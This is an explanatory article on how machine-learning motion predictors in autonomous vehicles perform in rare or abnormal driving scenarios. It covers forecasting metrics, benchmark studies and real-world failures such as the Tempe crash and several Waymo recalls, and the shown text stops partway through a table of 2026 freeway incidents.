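# Predicting rare and abnormal driving scenarios with machine learning in autonomous vehicles

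## What does a driving system predict, and what makes a scenario abnormal?

An autonomous vehicle uses sensors and software in place of a human driver. Much of that software consists of models that learn from recorded driving, because nobody can write rules for everything that happens on a street. Among other tasks, these models forecast where each nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian will be in a few seconds. They do this well in ordinary traffic and less well in rare situations, which are often the ones where a wrong forecast hurts somebody. Researchers disagree about how to identify those situations, partly because they use words like "abnormal" to mean different things.

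Engineers usually split the driving task into three stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds. Prediction forecasts the path of each object. Planning then chooses the vehicle's own path based on those forecasts. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the use of deep learning in all three stages. Mistakes pass from one stage to the next. If perception misses a pedestrian, the prediction stage does not forecast that person's path, and the planner does not brake for them.

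The vehicle's actions also influence other road users. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, point out that a vehicle which goes left or right around an obstacle takes options away from other road users, who may then change their plans. The manoeuvre can therefore make a previously correct forecast wrong.

An end-to-end driving model merges the stages into a single learned model that maps sensor input to the vehicle's own planned path, and training adjusts all of it together. Such a model still has to anticipate other road users in some sense to avoid hitting them, but it need not produce an explicit forecast that an engineer can read. When a separate motion predictor (a learned model that forecasts the paths of surrounding road users) is wrong about a particular cyclist, researchers can measure the error in metres,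 whereas with an end-to-end model they may only see that the vehicle chose a bad path.

### What goes into a motion predictor and what comes out

The input is a short record of the recent past plus a map. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a Waymo dataset that stores the position, size, heading and velocity of every tracked object ten times a second. The predictor receives one second of this history and forecasts the next eight. The map uses lines and polygons to represent lane centres, road edges, crosswalks and stop signs, and the input also includes the state of the traffic signals. In *Argoverse 2* (2023), a dataset from a self-driving fleet in six American cities, the predictor receives five seconds of history and forecasts the next six. The later part of each recorded track provides the right answer for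 the earlier part, so nobody has to label the answers by hand.

As these papers describe them, neither record includes an image of the road user. Both represent a pedestrian as a moving point or box with a heading, so the predictor receives no information about a glance over the shoulder.

Baseline tests by Ettinger and colleagues show how much the extra information improves predictions. For vehicles, assuming that every object keeps its present velocity gave an average error of 11 metres over eight seconds. A neural network that saw only past motion and could make six guesses had an average error of 2.63 metres for its best guess. Adding the map, the signals and the interactions between road users reduced that error to 1.34 metres. The researchers had deliberately favoured objects that do not travel straight at constant speed, so the constant-velocity rule did worse here than it would on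 an average stretch of road.

A predictor outputs several candidate futures, called modes, because the same past can lead to different outcomes. There are often six, each with a probability. A car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, and the average of the two is a path that no driver would take. Most predictors forecast each road user separately, which can produce incompatible futures, such as a car turning through a pedestrian who is crossing. Ettinger and colleagues therefore argue for forecasting road users jointly.

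Three scores dominate the field. All of them compare the modes with the path that the road user really took.

- minFDE, the minimum final displacement error, is the distance in metres between the true end point and the nearest end point among the modes. In symbols it is the minimum over k of ‖pₖ(T) − q(T)‖, where pₖ is the k-th mode, q the true path and T the last moment of the forecast.
- minADE, the minimum average displacement error, is the average distance along the whole path between the true path and the mode that fits it best.
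- The miss rate is the share of cases in which no mode ends close enough to the truth. The usual limit is 2 metres.

The exact definitions of these measures vary. "Fits best" normally means the lowest average distance, but *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, chooses the mode with the best end point and averages its error, which can give a higher figure for the same forecast. The Waymo benchmark also replaces the flat 2-metre limit with one that depends on speed, direction and time. It allows half a metre of error sideways and one metre lengthways for a walking pedestrian three seconds ahead. It allows 3 metres sideways, nearly the width of a lane, for a car travelling at 11 metres per second or more, eight seconds ahead.

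### A pedestrian between parked cars

Suppose a pedestrian walks along the kerb at 1.4 metres per second, beside a row of parked cars. At a gap between two cars, she turns and walks straight across the road. Three seconds later she is 4.2 metres from the kerb, past the parked cars and in the vehicle's lane. When she turns, the predictor has six modes for her. The numbers are invented, but the output has the usual form.

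| Mode | End point after 3 s (metres along the kerb, metres into the road) | Probability | Distance from the true end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on at the same pace | 4.2, 0 | 0.55 | 5.9 m |
| Walks on more slowly | 2.8, 0 | 0.15 | 5.0 m |
| Stops at the kerb | 0, 0 | 0.12 | 4.2 m |
| Walks on faster | 5.6, 0 | 0.08 | 7.0 m |
| Steps into the gap and waits | 0, 1.2 | 0.07 | 3.0 m |
| Turns back | −1.4, 0 | 0.03 | 4.4 m |

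The nearest mode, in which she steps into the gap and waits, gives a minFDE of 3.0 metres, which is a miss under the 2-metre rule and a clear miss under Waymo's. The minADE is only 1.6 metres if she covers the 1.2 metres in the first second of that mode, because the errors after one, two and three seconds are then 0.2, 1.6 and 3.0 metres.

If the pedestrian walks more slowly and is 3 metres from the kerb after three seconds, about a metre into the lane, the minFDE falls to 1.8 metres. The 2-metre rule then no longer counts a miss, even though none of the six modes puts her in front of the car. *Argoverse 2* acknowledges that errors for pedestrians are small because pedestrians are slow, and that a small error about a pedestrian can matter more than a large one about a vehicle. Liu and Feng make a similar point about jaywalking, where a slight error in the forecast path can cause a false alarm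 or a missed one.

Another weakness is that none of the three scores uses the probabilities. If "turns back" were replaced with a mode that crosses the road and ends 0.2 metres from the truth, still with a probability of 0.03, minFDE would drop from 3.0 metres to an excellent 0.2. Yet 97% of the probability would still be on futures in which the pedestrian stays out of the lane. A variant called brier-minFDE accounts for this by adding (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the probability of the nearest mode (*SHARP*, 2026). Here that gives 0.2 + 0.94, or 1.14. But the penalty can never exceed 1, so a predictor that gives almost no probability to what actually happens is penalised no more than for one extra metre of error.

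Ettinger and colleagues tested how a model's scores change as it is allowed to offer more modes. Its minADE kept improving, since one lucky guess is enough for a good score. They preferred mean average precision, which penalises confident modes that turn out wrong and gives equal weight to eight shapes of path, so that U-turns count as much as driving straight. The model's mean average precision peaked at three modes for forecasts of three and five seconds, and at six modes for forecasts of eight seconds.

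### Four things that "abnormal" can mean

Marko and colleagues contrast abnormal behaviour with "nominal" behaviour, the most likely kind. They warn that learned models tend to predict nominal behaviour because data on rule-breaking and other odd conduct is scarce. This contrast is a reasonable starting point, but it groups together at least four different properties that a scene may have.

A scene can be statistically rare, such as one with a cyclist on a motorway. Rarity depends on what happens on the roads, not on which model is driving, and much less unusual scenes can also be rare. *Argoverse* (2019), the predecessor of *Argoverse 2*, found in its search for interesting tracks that most cars in any given frame are parked or moving at nearly constant velocity.

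A scenario can be abnormal because it is hard to predict, as when a driver changes lanes abruptly without any warning in the earlier motion. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measures this difficulty by the minimum final displacement error (minFDE) of an existing predictor, so the result depends on which predictor is used. The same group had already criticized this way of listing hard scenes in *AMD* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025), because the lists differ from model to model.

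A scenario can be abnormal because it is dangerous. The usual measure of danger is time to collision, the time left before two road users meet if both keep their present velocity. *SAIL* ranks scenes by the inverse of this time, so a higher score means more danger. A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has two seconds left and scores 0.5 per second.

Finally, a scene can be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the model was trained. Electric scooters were out-of-distribution for any predictor whose training data predates them, and Marko and colleagues list them among the changes that a deployed system must expect. In the *Argoverse 2* tests, for example, a predictor trained on the new dataset had a minFDE of 2.91 metres, while the same design trained on the older *Argoverse* data had 6.82 metres. Part of that gap arises because the older data covers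 only three seconds of future and the test required six.

A scenario can have one of these properties without the others. A combine harvester on a main road is rare, but it moves at a steady speed, so almost any predictor will place it correctly. Close following in heavy traffic is common but dangerous. Rao and colleagues suspect that it explains why the riskiest 1% of scenes in their results were slightly easier to predict at short range than the riskiest 2%, although their measure registers following only while the gap is closing. An out-of-distribution scene need not be rare, since scooters may be on every street of a city that a model's training data left out. A scene that is rare on the road can also be common in training data. The *Argoverse 2* developers, for example, chose recordings to favour unusual and difficult tracks.

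*SAIL* also measures how much two of these meanings, difficulty and risk, overlap. It compares the hardest 5% of cases with the riskiest 5% on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes. The number of cases in both groups, divided by the number in either, was 1.4%. Two unrelated groups of that size would overlap by about 2.6%, so the hardest cases were, if anything, less likely than others to be among the riskiest. For the top 20% of each, the overlap was 10.7%, against roughly 11% by chance. The exact figures depend on one dataset and a baseline predictor from 2020, and a low overlap does not prove that each measure identifies something important. Still, the results are evidence against the habit of treating difficult cases and dangerous cases as the same.

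The popular labels for abnormal scenarios are imprecise. Rao and colleagues write of "edge cases" and "corner cases" without defining either, and in practice developers use the terms for any scene that worries them. "Long tail" is somewhat better, since it refers to the many kinds of scenario that are each rare but together make up a lasting share of driving. But Liu and Feng complain that people in the field use the phrase loosely and seldom define it.

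An abnormal scenario is most usefully defined as a driving situation that is rare and differs from the patterns a model was mostly trained on. Because this definition leaves out difficulty and danger, researchers can test whether abnormal scenarios are difficult or dangerous. If a researcher instead selects the 1% of scenes with the largest errors and reports that errors there are large, the finding is true by construction and doesn't show whether rare scenes are hard.

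### Two kinds of probability

"Probability" also has two meanings that are easily confused. Occurrence probability is how often a scenario or event happens in traffic, per mile, per hour or per encounter. Model probability is the number a predictor assigns to an outcome in the current scene, such as the 0.07 for the pedestrian who steps into the gap and waits.

Suppose a vehicle passes two pedestrians per mile who are walking beside a gap between parked cars, and one in a hundred of them steps out into the lane. The occurrence probability is then 1 in 100 per encounter, or one event every 50 miles. A predictor that gives stepping out a model probability of 0.01 in each encounter matches this frequency, even though its most probable mode is wrong every time somebody steps out. The predictor in the table offered no crossing mode, which amounts to a probability of zero. Both predictors could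 have the same most probable mode in every encounter and would then tie on any metric that uses only that mode, but only the first gives the planner a reason to slow down.

A low model probability is not in itself an error, because low values are normal when several outcomes are about equally likely. At a busy junction with three exits, a good predictor may give each exit a probability of about a third, and one of its predicted paths will still end within a metre of the vehicle's actual position.

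A forecast can be accurate even when the scenario itself has a low probability of occurring. A vehicle may meet a fallen tree blocking the whole road only once in many thousands of miles, but the cars ahead will almost certainly stop, and a predictor can correctly assign that outcome a high probability. Rarity harms prediction indirectly, by leaving few examples for training and testing.

Marko and colleagues want predictors to cover every safety-relevant case, not just the average one, and to attach a statistical confidence to each. These confidences are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs across many similar scenes. A single scene isn't enough to check this. If a predictor gives a 0.01 probability that a pedestrian will step out, and the pedestrian does, the forecast may still have been correct.

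## How much less accurate are motion predictors in rare scenarios?

Published estimates range from no extra error to errors about 11 times as large. The range is wide mainly because researchers choose difficult cases in different ways. Some select the cases with the largest errors. Others select dangerous encounters or abrupt manoeuvres, or test on traffic situations left out of the training data.

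### Each predictor's worst cases

Some of the largest estimates come from *SAIL*, which compared five predictors on nuScenes. Other groups published four of them between 2021 and 2024, and the fifth, also called SAIL, is the paper's own. Each predictor received two seconds of history and predicted five possible trajectories for the next six seconds. For each predictor, Rao and colleagues ranked the test cases by its minFDE and averaged the error over the worst cases.

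| Predictor | minFDE, all cases | Worst 5% | Worst 1% | Worst 1% relative to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | 2.52 m | 12.44 m | 21.92 m | 8.7 times |
| Q-EANet | 2.45 m | 11.49 m | 18.78 m | 7.7 times |
| LAformer | 2.42 m | 11.61 m | 19.03 m | 7.9 times |
| MTR | 2.61 m | 13.37 m | 21.69 m | 8.3 times |
| SAIL | 2.42 m | 10.72 m | 17.21 m | 7.1 times |

A predicted end point that is 20 metres off after six seconds is equivalent to misjudging a car's speed by 12 km/h for the whole period. The worst 5% of cases account for 22 to 26% of the total error, depending on the predictor. Without them, Q-EANet's average error would fall from 2.45 to about 2.0 metres. LAformer and SAIL have the same average error, 2.42 metres, but differ by 1.8 metres on the worst 1% of cases.

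*Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Rao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same comparison with two more of the group's predictors. On the worst 1%, AMD had a minFDE of 18.5 metres and SAML, a newer design, had 14.7 metres. The figures for the four outside designs are identical to those in *SAIL*, so they appear to be the same measurements rather than independent confirmation. When SAML was trained on half the data, its average error rose by 9% and its error on the worst 1% rose by 31%.

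Cases selected for their large errors will have large errors whether or not their scenarios are rare, so the roughly eightfold ratio doesn't show that predictors are eight times less accurate in rare scenarios. Suppose that no kind of scenario were harder than any other, and that errors varied purely by chance according to an exponential distribution, in which larger errors become steadily rarer. The largest fraction q of the errors would then average m(1 + ln(1/q)), where m is the average over all cases. For the worst 1%, this is 5.6m, so a predictor with an average error of 2.45 metres would average 13.7 metres. The measured 17 to 22 metres is higher, so real errors are more concentrated in the worst cases than in this example. Still, selecting cases by their errors could by itself produce most of the eightfold ratio.

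Some of the large errors also come from everyday events, so a ranking by error mixes ordinary scenarios with unusual ones. In one failure that Rao and colleagues illustrate, a car stopped at the line of a junction while SAIL forecast that it would drive on. The predictor had no information about the traffic signal. Other failures involve unusual events, such as a car reversing on a two-way road while SAML forecast forward motion.

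### Cases that one baseline selects for everybody

Ranking cases separately for each predictor means that each is tested on a slightly different set. The older practice is to rank the cases once, by the errors of a fixed baseline predictor, and test every predictor on the same list. This biases the comparison against the baseline. Its error in a given case depends partly on how hard the case is for any predictor and partly on its own particular weaknesses, so the list over-represents cases where those weaknesses raised its error the most. A predictor with different weaknesses will do better on that list even if the two are equally accurate overall.

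Rao and colleagues also report a comparison of this kind for two-second predictions, with the 2020 predictor Trajectron++ as the baseline. A version of Trajectron++ had a minFDE of 4.43 metres on the hardest 1% of cases and 0.39 metres over all cases, a ratio of 11. For the other predictors, the ratio was between 7 and 10. The way the hardest cases were selected probably explains only part of that difference, because the Trajectron++ version was also the least accurate over all cases.

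Rao and colleagues ranked each predictor by its own errors when they tested SAML because of this bias. That makes the comparison between predictors fairer, but it is still circular because the errors determine which scenarios are counted. The worst-1% figure shows how bad a predictor's errors get, but finding out whether rare scenarios cause them requires choosing the scenarios without looking at the errors.

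### Splits by danger and by manoeuvre

Rao and colleagues also sorted nuScenes by properties of the traffic that they could measure without a predictor. They ranked cases by inverse time to collision and labelled four kinds of abrupt manoeuvre using jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and how fast the heading changes.

By these splits, prediction error is up to about twice as high in rare scenarios. Six seconds ahead, Q-EANet's minFDE was 0.89 metres in normal driving, 1.14 in abrupt acceleration, 1.15 in abrupt deceleration, 1.37 in sharp turns and 1.64 in abrupt lane changes. It was 1.65 metres on the riskiest 1% of cases, compared with 0.86 metres on cases outside the riskiest 5%. One second ahead, the error in abrupt lane changes was nearly three times that in normal driving, but both errors were small, at 0.26 and 0.09 metres.

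These distances are not comparable with those in the table of worst cases, which allowed five modes. Rao and colleagues do not state how many modes the splits allow, but their general set-up uses 25. On the same dataset and with the same six-second horizon, Q-EANet's minFDE over all cases is 0.99 metres in the splits and 2.45 metres with five modes. Extra modes are the most likely reason for the difference. SAIL's error over all cases, for example, falls from 6.45 metres with one mode to 2.42 with five and 1.99 with ten.

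The extra modes may also shrink the gap between lane changes and normal driving, because one of 25 predicted paths is likely to come near even an abrupt lane change. With five modes, the gap could well be more than twofold.

Q-EANet's exact figures are also somewhat doubtful. A minFDE of 1.45 metres on the riskiest 5% of cases and 0.86 metres on the rest implies an overall average of 0.89 metres, but the paper gives 0.99. A year earlier, in *AMD*, Rao and colleagues split nuScenes by time to collision and found that their predictor was more accurate on the riskiest cases. Its minFDE at six seconds was 0.72 metres on the riskiest 1% and 0.88 metres over all cases.

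In the manoeuvre split, the 24 errors that *AMD* lists for the AMD predictor at four and six seconds are identical to the 24 that *SAIL* lists for SAIL. Two differently trained predictors are very unlikely to agree to the centimetre that often, so one of the tables probably contains figures that belong to the other predictor. The Q-EANet figures are not duplicated, but they come from the same table as SAIL's. The evidence therefore supports little more precision than "roughly twofold".

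The hardest cases overlap little with the most abrupt manoeuvres or the riskiest encounters. A figure in *SAIL* implies that only about 9% of the hardest 5% of cases were also among the 5% with the most abrupt motion, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

Both splits also sort scenarios by the whole recorded path, including the part that the predictor has to forecast. They therefore measure forecast error given that somebody does something abrupt or dangerous. A vehicle on the road cannot sort its encounters this way, because the lane change has not yet happened when the predictor makes its forecast.

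### Unfamiliar combinations of circumstances

*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) sorted cases using only the history that the predictor receives. It took about 500,000 recorded paths from the Waymo dataset and described each road user's situation in two parts. The ego context covers the road user's own motion, lane, speed relative to the limit, and distance to features such as stop signs and crosswalks. The social context covers the surrounding traffic, including where other road users are and how fast the gaps are closing. For each type of road user, a clustering algorithm sorted the ego and social contexts into 11 groups each, giving 121 possible combinations.

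The researchers then withheld some combinations of contexts from training. In their closed-world test, the training data includes both contexts but never together. To take an invented example, it might include cars turning right and cars with a cyclist coming up beside them, but no right-turning car with a cyclist beside it. In the open-world test, the training data lacks at least one of the two contexts. To decide what to withhold, the researchers looked for the contexts in which a Kalman filter, a simple method that extrapolates current motion, made the largest errors.

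They trained a small version of MTR, one of the designs in the table of worst cases, to predict six modes over eight seconds. They also trained a version with two additions to the network.

| Test | MTR, familiar cases | MTR, withheld cases | Modified MTR, familiar cases | Modified MTR, withheld cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world, minFDE | 4.63 m | 4.99 m | 4.41 m | 4.84 m |
| Open-world, minFDE | 4.33 m | 5.15 m | 4.28 m | 5.01 m |

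For the original MTR, minFDE was 7.8% higher on withheld cases in the closed-world test and 19.0% higher in the open-world test. Stoler and colleagues average the increases in minFDE, minADE and brier-minFDE to get performance gaps of 5.0% in the closed-world test and 14.7% in the open-world test. The closed-world average is low partly because minADE rose by only 0.2%.

These gaps are much smaller than the twofold gap for abrupt lane changes, partly because of how the test was designed. The withheld cases were only about 20% harder for the Kalman filter than the familiar ones. The researchers also gave each band of difficulty equal weight in the averages, to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. All the cases come from recorded traffic, and Stoler and colleagues acknowledge that truly safety-critical scenarios are rare or absent in such data, so the withheld cases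 may include few or none of them.

The distances in the table suggest that the missing contexts explain only part of the larger open-world gap, although Stoler and colleagues attribute the gap to them. MTR's error on the withheld cases was nearly the same in both tests, at 4.99 and 5.15 metres. About two thirds of the difference between the gaps comes from the familiar cases, which were easier to predict in the open-world test.

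With both additions to the network, the reported gaps fell to 2.8% in the closed-world test and 11.5% in the open-world test. But these percentages compare the modified predictor's error on withheld cases with the original MTR's error on familiar ones. The modified predictor also improved on familiar cases, so its gap is larger when measured against its own error there. That gap is 7.2% in the closed-world test, wider than the original 5.0%, and 12.8% in the open-world test. On withheld cases, its minFDE fell by about 3% in both tests, a modest improvement, and in the closed-world test it fell more on familiar cases.

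### Moving to another dataset

Testing a predictor on a dataset it wasn't trained on changes the roads, the sensors and the drivers all at once. In the *Argoverse 2* test, training on the older dataset more than doubled the error, although the longer forecast explains part of the increase. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) cites a similar finding from FollowNet, a benchmark for models of how one car follows another. Models trained on NGSIM, a dataset recorded by fixed cameras on American highways, did poorly on other datasets.

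A model may fail to transfer to new traffic even if that traffic is normal. According to the same paper, NGSIM has well-known measurement errors in vehicle positions, the gaps between vehicles, and which vehicle is following which. A model trained on NGSIM may have learned those errors along with the driving behavior.

Differences between datasets can be as large as the gap between average and worst cases. Rao and colleagues tested SAML on NGSIM and on highD, a dataset that drones recorded above German highways. For predictions five seconds ahead, SAML's root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 2.41 metres on NGSIM and 0.33 metres on highD, a sevenfold difference even though both datasets contain mostly ordinary highway driving. The errors of an older design, WSiP, were 4.34 and 3.14 metres, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the predictor. A predictor's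 error in rare scenarios is therefore hard to interpret without its error in ordinary driving from the same dataset.

### Crashes and near misses

The most direct evidence would be forecasts from the seconds before real collisions, but little of it exists because few crashes have been recorded. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports that SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving, captured only hundreds of crashes, compared with thousands of near-crashes. Test sets are smaller still because researchers need most of the recordings for training. If a predictor missed in 18 of 60 test crashes, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate would run from about 18% to 42%.

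Ning, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *From Cues to Horizons*, used cases of safe driving, near-crashes and crashes from SHRP2. They reason that risk can change within seconds and can differ between candidate paths, so their predictor estimates the danger along several possible futures. Its minFDE at five seconds was 29.1% lower than that of existing models. This figure is for the whole dataset, so it doesn't show how much larger the errors are in crashes than in safe driving. The predictor also forecasts the path of the vehicle at the centre of the scene, which in SHRP2 is presumably the car that carried the recording equipment, whereas an autonomous vehicle mainly needs forecasts of the other vehicles.

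Another way to get enough dangerous events is to stage them. For *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024), volunteers drove in a simulator while an algorithm triggered hazards at random. The researchers recorded 1,879 events, including the drivers' attempts to avoid a collision, far more than they could have gathered safely on a road. But the volunteers knew they could not be hurt, so they may have braked and swerved differently from drivers in real danger.

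### Whether the error would have changed the vehicle's action

Displacement error measures how wrong a forecast is, but a large error may have no effect on what the vehicle should do. If a car two lanes away accelerates and ends up 20 metres beyond the nearest mode, the error is harmless because the vehicle should carry on as before. A smaller error can matter more. If a car in the next lane drifts 1.5 metres towards the vehicle's lane, every mode may still keep it in the middle of its own lane. With a car 1.8 metres wide and lanes 3.5 metres wide, about 0.65 metres of the car would then be in the vehicle's lane. The vehicle should slow down, but the forecast does not show the need to, and the error is too small to count as a miss under the 2-metre rule.

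Safety depends on how often a wrong forecast leads the vehicle to a worse action in encounters where somebody could be hurt. Ranking cases by error does not select those encounters. Ranking them by collision risk comes closer, although inverse time to collision also ranks routine close following highly. The *LongComp* design is suited to estimating what happens when a vehicle meets traffic unlike its training data, whether or not that traffic is dangerous. With any of these methods, researchers would still have to measure the vehicle's response, and none of the nuScenes or *LongComp* comparisons includes a planner.

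*Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) warns against treating lower prediction error as lower crash risk, because the study tested neither the vehicle's interventions nor collisions. The paper argues that making large errors less frequent could help even when the average barely improves. It sets the threshold for a large error at 1 metre, but acknowledges that the researchers chose this value themselves and have not shown that it separates safe forecasts from unsafe ones. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* recommends adding surrogate safety measures, such as time to collision, which stand in for crashes when there are too few to count.

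*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) goes further by checking forecasts for collisions that did not happen. It covers drivers who change lanes to get past a crash. The researchers count a false crash when the lane changer's forecast path intersects the path another vehicle actually took. They found that widely dispersed forecasts produced more false crashes. This measure is more relevant to planning, since a false crash could make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. But the test data contained no real collision, so the measure cannot detect a forecast that misses one, and a predictor that never forecast any conflict would score perfectly.

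A fuller test would run the planner twice on each case, once with the forecast and once with the recorded future, and count how often the recorded future led to a safer action. Even this test is limited, because the recording contains only what other road users did in response to the original driver, and they might have done something else if the vehicle had acted differently.

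## What have failures on public roads shown?

Driving on public roads tests the whole vehicle, including the planner that the benchmarks leave out, so the motion predictor may not be the cause of a failure. Of the nine cases in the table below, two are clearly forecasting failures, and in two more, forecasting was only part of the cause. Most of the rest involve things that a motion predictor does not forecast, such as chains, traffic cones and floodwater.

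Much of the evidence comes from recall reports. Manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, even if they have already fixed them (NBC Washington, *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*). For a driverless car, a "recall" usually means an over-the-air software update.

The table sorts the cases by the step that failed. In a detection failure, the system misses or misidentifies an object or sign. In a forecast failure, it detects a road user but predicts the wrong movement. In a response failure, it has the information it needs, but the vehicle still does the wrong thing.

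| Case | What went wrong | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | Software kept relabelling a pedestrian and lost her path | Detection, then forecast and response |
| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | Software misjudged the movement of the bus | Forecast |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Software misjudged the movement of the pickup | Forecast |
| Waymo, chains and gates, 2022–2024 | Cars hit barriers that were hard to see | Detection |
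| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Cars drove on while the bus was still stopped | Response, after a change to the forecasts |
| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Car slowed for the water but did not stop | Response |
| Waymo, construction zones, April–May 2026 | Cars missed closures or gave other hazards priority | Detection, response or both |
| Waymo, police hand signals, May 2026 | Car moved off after losing sight of the officer | Detection and response |
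| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, October–November 2026 | Cars entered closed lanes and kept driving | Unclear, probably not forecast |

### A bending bus and a backwards pickup

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 10 miles per hour. Cruise said its software had detected both halves of the bus and correctly treated them as one vehicle that can bend. Then the rear half blocked the front half from view. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from the expected movement of the front half, although the rear half was slowing down directly ahead, and the car braked too late. Nobody was hurt. Cruise changed the software within days and recalled 300 vehicles.

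Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, but the problem arose from the combination of a bus that bends and a front half that was no longer visible to the sensors. This resembles the closed-world test by Stoler and colleagues, in which a predictor has been trained on two circumstances separately but never together, though this is a guess about what Cruise's training data contained.

In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards, with the pickup angled across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A car from Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest American robotaxi fleet, misjudged where the pickup would go and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said its software had made a wrong forecast because the two trucks persistently faced different directions, and it recalled 444 vehicles in February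 2024.

This case fits the definition of an abnormal scenario better than any other in the table. Nearly every vehicle in recorded traffic moves in the direction it points, so a motion predictor, which takes heading as an input, can easily learn to rely on it. A simple rule that assumed the pickup would keep its current velocity might have predicted its motion better.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

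The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was about 110 metres away. Hard braking from that speed on a dry road takes roughly 30 metres. Over the next four seconds, the software switched repeatedly between labelling her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an unknown object without a history as stationary, and it generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would stay in its lane. She was walking steadily across the road the whole time, but the software was no longer using the earlier positions that would have shown this.

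Uber's software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to keep false alarms from causing sudden stops, and the delay used up most of the remaining time. The car was still going 39 miles per hour when it hit the pedestrian. The test driver had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

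The forecasts were badly wrong, mainly because the labels were unstable and Uber's engineers had tied the path history to the label. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Both were design decisions, so the crash is poor evidence about how well a modern learned predictor handles rare behaviour. It does show how an error in an early stage can ruin an otherwise easy forecast.

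### School buses

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo cars sometimes stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on before the bus had switched off the lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo had already designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, but this behaviour appeared only with a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. The updated software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way.

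Waymo did not report that the new forecasts were less accurate, so this was not clearly a forecasting error. A more accurate forecast of what a bus driver wants could have led to the same result if the rule for responding to it was bad. The fix Waymo described also changes the response, by giving staying put for a stopped school bus priority over clearing the way. The scenario was not especially abnormal either, since school buses stop with their lights flashing on every school day.

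All the cars received the update between 5 and 17 November 2025, but it does not seem to have ended the problem. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses, at least five of them after the company had told the district of a fix. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had failed, and most of the violations in question came after the update, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Some may have a different cause. For example, a car that never stops for the bus has a different fault from one that stops and then leaves too early.

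### A flood that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that this happened in San Antonio during severe weather. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

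A motion predictor could not have helped, because the danger was water, not a road user. The system had also detected the hazard, so the fault lay mainly in how the car responded. The software may have underestimated the depth, which would make this partly a detection failure, but Waymo's filing gave no estimate of depth. Even so, a hazard that is only potentially impassable can be reason enough to stop. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle, but it is not an adequate response to water that can carry a car away. If the chance of losing control is one in ten, waiting or turning round is far safer than driving in.

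Waymo's first remedy, introduced on the day of the incident, used weather-based controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It did not improve the cars' ability to judge water. The company was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May. That month, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The pause suggests that the restrictions had not covered enough roads or storms.

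### Construction zones and closed lanes

The sequence of failures on freeways is the best documented. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended by Waymo on 2 July, covers a recall of 3,871 vehicles and describes the events up to June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the counts for October and November.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
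|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, Waymo cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on all its driverless cars, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
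| 1 October–6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
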